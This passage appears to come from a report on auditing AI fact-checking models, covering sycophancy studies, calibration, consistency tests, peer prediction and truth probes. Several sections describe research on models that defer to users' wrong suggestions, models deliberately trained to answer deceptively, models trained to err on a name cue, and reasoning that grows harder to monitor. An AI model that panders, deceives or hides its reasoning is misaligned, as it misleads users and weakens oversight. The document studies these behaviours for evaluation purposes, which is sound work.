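An opinion test that uses only one wording can miss most of the influence that opinions have on a model. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 trivia and science questions with short, definite answers. They added a right or wrong suggestion to each question in 21 framings, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X" or "My friend said that the answer is X". The models received no documents, so they could compare the suggestion only with what they had learned in training.

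The framing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had by far the most influence. When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most influential framing, "An expert in this area said the answer is X", lowered accuracy by 16 points. Hedged opinions had the least influence, which is reasonable, since someone who is unsure is more likely to be wrong.

The result for "we" is less alarming than it looks, because if a user says "we think X" and then asks what "we" think, X is a fair answer to the question as worded. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the framing may change the task. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" The drop for this version was at most 16 points, because no framing except the first "we" version did worse than the expert one. At least 13 points of the 29-point drop therefore come from asking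 what "we" think rather than what "you" think. A fact-checking model should still handle such wording, because people do write "we all know this is false, right?"

When the user suggested a wrong answer, larger models were better at keeping an answer that was already right, but no better at correcting one that was wrong. Models made such corrections only about 10% of the time on average. However, the questions that a large model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones a small model gets wrong, so the same correction rate may hide some improvement. When the user suggested the right answer, larger models in most families accepted it more often.

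Seo and colleagues conclude that a user's expertise matters little, whereas Tang and Lin found that an expert label changes many answers. These findings are compatible because Tang and Lin's expert was an outside AI, not the user. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, "I am an expert in this area" and "I am not an expert in this area" led to accuracies within 2 points of each other, while an outside expert had a large effect. Models seem to give less weight to what users say about themselves than to what they report about others. That isn't obviously rational, because the model can't verify either statement.

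The effect also depends on who is said to hold the opinion. In Seo and colleagues' test, attributing the suggestion to ChatGPT had less effect than attributing it to any person or article. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the same opinions shifted models much more when attributed to human experts than to friends or other language models, whether the opinions were right or wrong. Tang and Lin may therefore have underestimated the effect of a human expert, such as a professional fact-checker. An auditor should test that case using the names of real fact-checking organisations.

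People also express opinions without stating them. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one small model, Minerva-7B, with falsehoods in different positions. The model made 18 errors when the question assumed the falsehood was true, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It made one to four errors on the same facts when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

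*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) found a similar weakness in much stronger models. Its score measures how far the belief expressed in an answer follows the user's apparent belief when the user offers no new evidence. Both beliefs are on a log-odds scale, and a score of 20 means the model's belief moves a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, the leading models scored from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a model with a score of 28 sounded 50% sure of a claim when the user was 20% sure, it would sound about 68% sure when the user was 80% sure. A test that counted only reversed verdicts could easily miss a shift like this.

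When the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, all 18 models' scores rose. The range for leading models became 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. The exact scores depend on who writes the prompts, since conversational scores were 8 to 22 points higher with prompts from one AI model than with prompts from another. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so a good assistant would have questioned the premise. A fact-checking audit should therefore include requests such as "Write a post explaining why unemployment fell last year", with attached evidence that it rose.

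## Test against answers that do not come from checkers

An auditor who alters a piece of evidence still has to judge which verdict the new version supports. Other tests don't depend on that judgement. The strongest compare a model's verdict with an answer fixed by events, a calculation or the tester. Weaker ones examine how confident the model is, whether its answers are consistent with each other, and how well they predict other models' answers. A model that only imitates checkers could still pass each of these tests.

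### Claims that events settle

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket post questions about future events and settle them once the outcome is known. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on such questions because the answers only became available after the models' training data ended. An auditor can do the same with figures that a statistics office hasn't released yet. The auditor records the model's verdict on a claim such as "unemployment fell last quarter" and checks it against the official figure when it is released.

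A model that mimics human judgment could do well on this test by repeating forecasters' predictions, which are often right. Scoring only the outcomes that surprised forecasters wouldn't help, because a truth-tracking model with the same information would have made the same predictions they did.

Asking just after the release is better, because the model can look up the figures but has no published fact-check to copy. Suppose the claim is that unemployment fell, and the figures confirm it although forecasters expected a rise. A model that reads the release will call the claim true, and one that repeats the general expectation will call it false. Surprises are uncommon, so the auditor would need to follow many releases.

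The outcome must not itself be a human verdict. He, Shirado and colleagues also asked models to predict which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted. They found a link between reasoning and accuracy in forecasting but could not show one for this task, and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth. Statistical offices revise their figures, which is a smaller problem, but the auditor should decide in advance which release counts.

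### Claims that anyone can recompute

Repeating a calculation can settle some claims about the past, even when the people involved remember things differently. One example comes from cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Each curve depends on a long number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to plant a weakness.

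Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best account anyone had of where the curves' seeds came from. Jerry Solinas of the NSA was said to have made them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He later forgot the sentence, and a bounty for the answer went unclaimed for three years.

In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found that the account was wrong. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts the generator with the current time in seconds, takes the output 20 bytes at a time, and tries each piece as a seed until one gives a valid curve. When the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of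 P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

Valsorda, who had offered the bounty, wrote a separate program to verify this, and anyone can do the same. Coincidence is not a serious possibility, because the chance of hitting a particular seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁶. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 8,000 pieces for each second covers about 5 × 10¹¹ of the 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

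The claim "the seeds came from a scrambled sentence" is false, but hardly any fact-checker would have rated it false a year earlier. Valsorda had hedged the story with "allegedly" when announcing the bounty, so a careful checker would probably have answered "not enough evidence" and a hurried one "true". A model trained to match either checker would have lost points for answering "false".

This doesn't show that Claude would trust a calculation over a human recollection. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the sentence theory. Claude may have come across the theory in training, but nobody was arguing for it. An auditor could test this by posing such a problem twice, once with the recollection and once without it.

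A calculation also settles only the part of a claim that it covers. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as were published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the rest were left out. He estimates that the NSA could have had at most about a billion options, too few for the attack critics had described. So the origin of the seeds is settled and a planted weakness is very unlikely, but the reason for the omission is still unknown. An auditor should grade these as three separate claims.

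Most political claims need only simple sums. A short program can recompute a percentage, an average or a ranking from official data. A model that only imitates checkers will still pass whenever the checkers did the sum correctly, so the most useful test claims are those on which a quick reading gives the wrong verdict. For example, wages that fall by 10% and then rise by 10% end up at 99% of their original level, not back where they started. Recomputing a figure doesn't test whether the underlying survey was any good.

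For mathematical claims, a program can check every step of a formal proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

### Worlds that the tester invents

An auditor can also invent a town, choose its unemployment rate, budget and election results, and then write documents that describe them, including official records and newspaper reports. The auditor knows the right verdict on every claim in advance, and no model can have memorised it.

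The main advantage of an invented town is that the auditor controls how many errors the model has a chance to repeat. Real checkers who are right on 90% of claims make only about ten errors per hundred claims. If a model repeats six of those ten, its true rate of repeating errors could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. In an invented town, the auditor can write 100 claims that the newspaper gets wrong and the records get right. If the model repeats 60 of those errors, the range narrows to between about 50% and 69%.

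The traps have to resemble mistakes that real checkers make. The test can catch a model that has learned to pass statistics quoted for the wrong year only if some claims about the invented town contain that error. The test can't detect habits based on a speaker's reputation for honesty, because the model can't have learned the reputation of an invented mayor.

The auditor's wording may also reveal the answers, just as the annotators' use of "did not" revealed them in FEVER. The auditor can prevent this by writing two versions of the town with opposite facts and using the same claims for both.

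### How sure the model is

If a model gives probabilities, we can test those too. The model is calibrated if claims turn out to be true as often as it predicts, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely are true. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

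Suppose a model gives ten claims a 90% probability of being true. If nine of them are true, it scores

(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09

If only six are true, it scores

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

The second score is worse than answering 50% every time.

These figures mean something different when the "outcome" is a checker's label. Take the 120 claims that quote a real statistic for the wrong year, all of them false, of which hurried checkers passed 100. Supervised learning on these labels teaches a model to give such claims a probability of 100/120, or 83%. Compare it with a model that follows the evidence and gives them 5%:

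| Brier score on the 120 claims | Measured against the labels | Measured against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that learned the checkers' split (83%)** | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| **Model that follows the evidence (5%)** | 0.75 | 0.003 |

A developer who reports good calibration against labels may therefore have measured how well the model predicts checkers' verdicts. The auditor should also ask for calibration figures on claims that events or calculations have settled.

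Even those figures can fail to reveal that a model is copying the checkers. If the checkers are right on 90% of claims, a model that copies every verdict with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.09. The auditor can detect the fault only by calculating calibration separately for each kind of claim. On the wrong-year claims, this model would be right one time in six but would still assign 90% confidence to each verdict.

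### Whether it admits not knowing

A fact-checker also needs to recognise when it can't reach a verdict. The firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this on its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. It is

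wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

Correct answers don't enter into it. Two imaginary models show what difference that makes:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Well-informed guesser | Cautious model that knows less |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 800 | 300 |
| **Wrong** | 120 | 70 |
| **Declined** | 80 | 630 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 60% | 10% |
| **Share of given answers that are wrong** | 13% | 19% |

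The cautious model has a far lower rate, but its answers are more likely to be wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate is a good measure of what a model does when it lacks an answer, but not of how reliable its answers are.

It is also about what a model knows, whereas "not enough evidence" in fact-checking is about the available documents. A model can sensibly decline to answer a question about an obscure date and still give a firm verdict on a claim that its sources don't settle.

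Scoring affects how much a model guesses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can only help a model's expected score. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Some rewards, including the main part of Veri-R1's, give points for matching a label and nothing otherwise, so they don't penalize wrong answers.

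Chatbots also seem to guess about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a benchmark from Britain's Open Data Institute that compared answers from Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT-4o and other models with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the models attempted every query and rarely admitted that they didn't know. The institute also found that giving the models sample answers made their replies shorter and less accurate. An auditor should therefore be wary of showing a model sample verdicts before testing it.

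A model that mimics human checkers can learn to answer "not enough evidence" wherever they usually do. Claims on which checkers gave a firm verdict without enough evidence would reveal the mimicry. One example is the claim that scientists had made the COVID-19 virus, which PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire."

### Whether its answers fit together

You can detect some errors without knowing the correct verdicts. If a model labels both "unemployment fell last year" and "unemployment did not fall last year" as true, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If it does this on 12 of 100 such pairs, at least 12 of its 200 verdicts are wrong. If a model instead gives probabilities, and assigns 80% to a claim and 45% to its negation, the two add up to 125% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is off by 12.5 points or more.

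Training on human labels can cause this fault. The specialists in Wilde and colleagues' study had to answer "true" unless the evidence clearly contradicted a claim. When the evidence clearly contradicts neither a claim nor its negation, that rule makes both "true". A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would contradict itself on every such claim.

Two similar tests are rewording a claim without changing its meaning and asking the same question again. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. A model answers easy questions many times and earns credit only if every answer is correct. The best of about 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit for 92.4% of question families. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

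A low error rate per answer can produce a gap of that size. If a model attempts each question ten times with the same chance of success on every attempt, it must be right 99.2% of the time to get 92.4% of questions right all ten times. Auditors who ask each question once will miss most of this instability.

Full Fact tested consistency over a longer period in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of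 cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Full Fact grades factual accuracy against benchmark answers that its own staff wrote, so the accuracy score measures agreement with human checkers. The consistency score doesn't need benchmark answers, but it can mislead when the facts change. If the government raises a benefit in April, a chatbot that gives the same figure in March and May is consistent but wrong in at least one of those months. Full Fact has a separate criterion, timeliness, for such cases.

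Inconsistent answers are evidence of error, but passing these tests is only weak evidence that a model's answers are true, because a model that consistently copies checkers' verdicts can easily pass. For example, a model that answered "Mostly True" to Kerry's claim in every wording on every day would be perfectly consistent, and it would reject the claim's negation too.

### Whether its changes of mind are predictable

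A subtler kind of coherence concerns how a model's confidence changes as it works on a claim. If you think a claim is 70% likely but expect further reading to leave you at 80%, you already have reason to be at 80%. A rational person's beliefs will change, but the average change should be zero, whatever the starting point. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues turned it into a test. They take the probability a model's first words express, *b*, and the change in that probability by the end of its reasoning, Δ*b*. They then fit a straight line across many questions:

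Δ*b* = β₀ + *M* × *b* + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the starting belief doesn't predict the change. If it is positive, the model's beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will rise by 6 points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and conference papers. A separate model read each answer and estimated how confident it sounded. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced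 the average score, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

The test is useful because its score seems to be related to accuracy. In forecasting, models with a test score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which is what someone would get by always answering 50%. Models with a test score of about 0.04 did worse than that. This is a correlation across set-ups, though it held after the researchers controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning.

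To compute a fact-checking model's Martingale Score, an auditor would record the probability the model assigns to a claim before it searches and again after it has read the evidence. Nobody yet knows how well the score works in this case, because He, Shirado and colleagues studied only reasoning without new evidence. The ideal score is exactly zero, but a model that never changes its probability also scores zero. A model that settles on the checkers' likely verdict at the start and keeps it would therefore pass, and only altering the evidence would expose it.

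The choice of claims can also distort the score. Fact-checkers' archives consist mostly of false claims. If every claim in the test is false and a model works this out each time, its probability always falls to zero. The change then equals minus the starting probability, so *M* is −1, and a model that got every answer right would appear severely biased. The auditor needs a set of claims with roughly the same mix of true and false as the model is given in use.

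### Letting the model label its own claims

Coherence can also replace human labels in training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives a pretrained model a pile of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of labels that fits together best. Each candidate set gets a score

*U* = α × *P* − *I*

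Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between them. Without *I*, the search could succeed by labelling everything "true". The search goes like this:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of those already chosen.
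3. Repair any contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same question can't both be true.
4. Keep the new label if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U*, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier labels where necessary, and then train the model on the result.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ICM did as well as one trained on the benchmark's correct labels, though an 8-billion-parameter model fell somewhat short. Training with ICM also matched training on correct labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, it clearly beat training on crowd-workers' labels.

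The Alpaca result depends on human judgment more than it appears to. Each crowd-worker training label came from one person, and the "correct" labels in the test were the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted a panel's majority vote better than labels from single annotators did.

A different experiment tested whether a model could tell which of two blog posts had a male author. It is more convincing because the correct answers came from the bloggers, who had stated their own gender. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on a test sample, while ICM, which used no human labels, reached about 80%, the same as training on the real answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse.

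ICM recovers whichever pattern is already prominent in the model, which may not be the one the tester has in mind. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

This matters for fact-checking because "what a fact-checker would say" may be a prominent pattern too. Fact-checkers' verdicts are easy to predict from one another and seldom contradict each other, so they could score as well on *U* as the truth does. On most claims, the verdicts match the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. If a model has learned a systematic error from its training data, making its labels more coherent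 may only make that error more consistent.

ICM is still useful in an audit. The developer can train a second copy of the model on the model's own coherent labels instead of the checkers' labels, then compare the two copies. Claims on which they disagree are good candidates for adjudication, because the checkers' labels may have changed the model's verdict.

### Scoring a model by its peers

Economists have long studied how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. One solution, peer prediction, pays people according to how much their answers help to predict other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. To score model A:

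1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate and usually much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is from the question alone.
3. The expert reads A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of models and every expert, and A's scores are averaged.

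A can be scored without anyone knowing the right answer. If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, A gains log(0.5) − log(0.2), or 0.92 using natural logarithms. If it falls from 20% to 10%, A loses 0.69.

The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict both good answers and bad ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those others can't predict the solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts start from the same assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If the assumptions differ, both results still hold approximately, provided there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population.

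They tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

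Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of the same models. Models acting as judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at telling the two versions apart as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. The method is still far from reliable on individual questions, because the honest version scored higher on only 44% to 81% of them, depending on the pairing of expert and model.

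The results by subject are the most important ones for fact-checking. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with real accuracy:

| Subject | Correlation between peer-prediction score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Biology** | 0.82 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.80 |
| **Physics** | 0.75 |
| **Humanities** | 0.02 |
| **General knowledge** | −0.56 |

A claim about a politician's record is more like general knowledge than physics, so on this evidence it would be unwise to rank fact-checking models by peer prediction alone. The choice of expert also matters. For single answers, Qiu and colleagues found that scores from one 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16. They recommend choosing experts by testing them on a few tasks with known answers, so even this method needs some settled claims.

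### Models that make the same mistakes

One objection to peer prediction is that it still rewards agreement, only with other models instead of human checkers. Qiu and colleagues considered a version of this objection, in which honest answers might have scored well merely because they resembled each other and most of the models were honest. They repeated the test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and the pattern was much the same. It also held for the question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained to win readers' approval, which nobody had instructed to deceive.

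Deceptive majorities are harder to handle. In groups of four copies of one Llama model, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when only one copy was deceptive. When two or three copies were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher. A much smaller expert still scored the honest answers higher with two deceptive copies, but its results with three were mixed.

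The objection is stronger for mimicry than for deception. The proofs concern honesty, meaning that a model reports what it has concluded. A model that has learned the checkers' errors as its own conclusions and reports them is honest in this sense. Suppose most of the models have learned to accept statistics quoted for the wrong year. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that model B will call such a claim true, and B does. If model A's answer repeats the usual verdict and raises the expert's estimate to 95%, A gains 0.64. If A's answer points out the wrong year and lowers the estimate to 20%, A loses 0.92, because its correct answer made the expert's prediction of B's verdict less accurate.

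A could avoid the loss by adding that most checkers miss this error, because the expert would then expect B to miss it too. But this would reward A for predicting checkers' verdicts, an ability the audit was meant to separate from knowing the truth.

How serious this is depends on how often the models are wrong together, and an auditor can measure that on settled claims. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10. If both are in fact wrong on 60, the correlation between their errors is

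(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. When *n* models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces error about as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models would. Ten models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more could never bring the figure above 1.8. A panel of ten chatbots that all agree may thus be little better than a single second opinion.

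Wack and Warren's warning about Grok and Sonar applies here too, because two models from different companies can still err in the same direction. They may have been trained on the same fact-checks, or by people with the same habits. The correlation between their errors may also be low on most claims but very high on a few recognisable kinds, which is where a systematic error would be found. An auditor who wants to use other models as a reference should measure this correlation for each kind of claim, and include at least one model whose developers kept fact-checkers' verdicts out of its training.

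## Look for truth and expected opinion inside the model

Every test so far examines only a model's verdicts, but two models can give the same wrong verdict for different reasons. For example, when a claim quotes a real statistic for the wrong year, one model may miss the mismatch, while another may detect it and still call the claim true because hurried checkers usually do. If an auditor alters the year in the evidence, neither model changes its verdict, so the test flags both models without showing why each one failed. The developer needs to know the reason, because fixing the first model means improving its reading, while fixing the second means improving its training.

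A model's written reasoning might show whether it follows the truth or the checkers' verdicts, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers therefore try to read a model's internal activity directly.

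### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers at each. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists, *h*, and turns it into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true claims lie towards one end and false claims towards the other.

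An auditor could use a probe on a fact-checking model like this:

1. Collect a few thousand claims that nobody disputes, half of them true, on many subjects.
2. Run each one through the model with its evidence, and save the activations from just before the model gives its verdict.
3. Fit the weights on some of the claims, separately for each layer, and test them on the rest.
4. Apply the probe to claims on which the checkers are known to be wrong, together with similar claims on which they are right.
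5. Compare the probe's readings with the model's verdicts.

The fourth step needs the similar claims because all the wrong-year claims are false. Without them, a probe that outputs "false" for any claim containing a statistic and a year would seem to detect the truth. The auditor can prevent this by reusing the paired extracts from the evidence test.

On the claims that the checkers got wrong, there are four possible results:

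| Model's verdict | Probe's reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | The model follows the evidence on these claims |
| **Wrong** | Right | The model holds the correct information but reports the expected verdict |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | The model missed the fact or absorbed the checkers' error, or the probe itself reads expected verdicts |
| **Right** | Wrong | The probe doesn't work on this kind of claim |

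The best evidence of mimicry that a probe can provide is a case where it reads the correct answer from the model's activations but the model gives the wrong verdict. This is not proof, because the activations may contain that information without it affecting the verdict.

When both are wrong, the auditor can fit another probe to the correct answers for half of the disputed claims and test it on the other half. If this probe does well, the model contains the information and the first probe missed it. If it does badly, the model may lack the information, although a simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

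### Searching for truth without labels

Somebody has to label the claims used to fit a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite readings. If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability that the "yes" version is true and *p*⁻ its probability for the "no" version, the method minimises the sum of two penalties:

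- consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would be satisfied by a probe that always answered 50%, and the confidence loss rules that out:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| **0.50** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
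| **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Before the search, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. Otherwise the easiest direction to find would be the one that shows whether the text ends with "yes" or "no".

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The averages leave out a sixth model, which had already trained on most of the datasets. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This fits the idea that a model can hold the right answer while giving the wrong one, but most of the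 other models were not misled.

CCS also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose without labels.

More seriously, logical consistency doesn't single out the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reduce both penalties to zero. For example, if *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 whenever fact-checkers would call a claim true, and the reverse whenever they wouldn't, then the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0 on every claim. The property "this claim has more than ten words" also gives zero loss.

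The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team at Google DeepMind also ran experiments to see whether a search would find them. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS and two similar methods did no better than chance on the reviews. Many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart instead.

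Their next experiment is closer to fact-checking. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. For a model further trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the topic that attitude concerned.

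For an auditor, a professional fact-checker is a more realistic example than Alice. A label-free probe may pick up what PolitiFact would say instead of what is true, and so may Wen and colleagues' method of labelling claims by coherence. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that a dataset may contain features that people can't detect but that are more prominent to a model than truth, so an auditor could not be sure of removing them all by hand.

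### Models trained to err on cue

To test whether a probe still works when a model's answers are wrong, researchers need a model whose errors they understand. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight small open models on each of 12 tasks. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In sums, for example, a result counted as correct for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. In another task, a statement counted as a contradiction for Bob whenever it contained a word such as "not". Schuster and colleagues' classifier learned the same shortcut from annotators' habits in FEVER.

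The researchers fitted probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice, then applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. The correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same in all of Alice's prompts, so the probes could have learned to detect either one. An auditor who fits a probe on undisputed claims faces the same ambiguity.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful behaviour. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's:

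| Bob's or Alice's hardest questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels, on Bob's questions** | 0.53 |
| **Best probe from Alice's easy questions, on Bob's questions** | 0.79 |
| **Probe fitted to correct labels, on Alice's questions** | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap on questions harder than any it had seen. An AUROC of 0.79 is still far too low to judge a single claim reliably. If the readings for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and half of the claims are true, a probe with that AUROC is right about 72% of the time.

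The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one. CCS rarely followed the output, but it recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers fitted it on all the data, including Bob's questions, it recovered only 15%, so its ability to use unlabelled questions was no advantage.

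These results are encouraging, but the experiment favoured the probe. Each model needed the correct answers for Alice's prompts, so training preserved them. If a real fact-checking model learned from flawed labels throughout, nothing in its training would reward keeping the correct answer on wrong-year claims. The experiment could be repeated without the names, by training models on labels with one systematic error in every context and then probing for the truth. If the probes still found it, that would be much stronger evidence that they can expose mimicry.

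### How well truth probes carry over to new subjects

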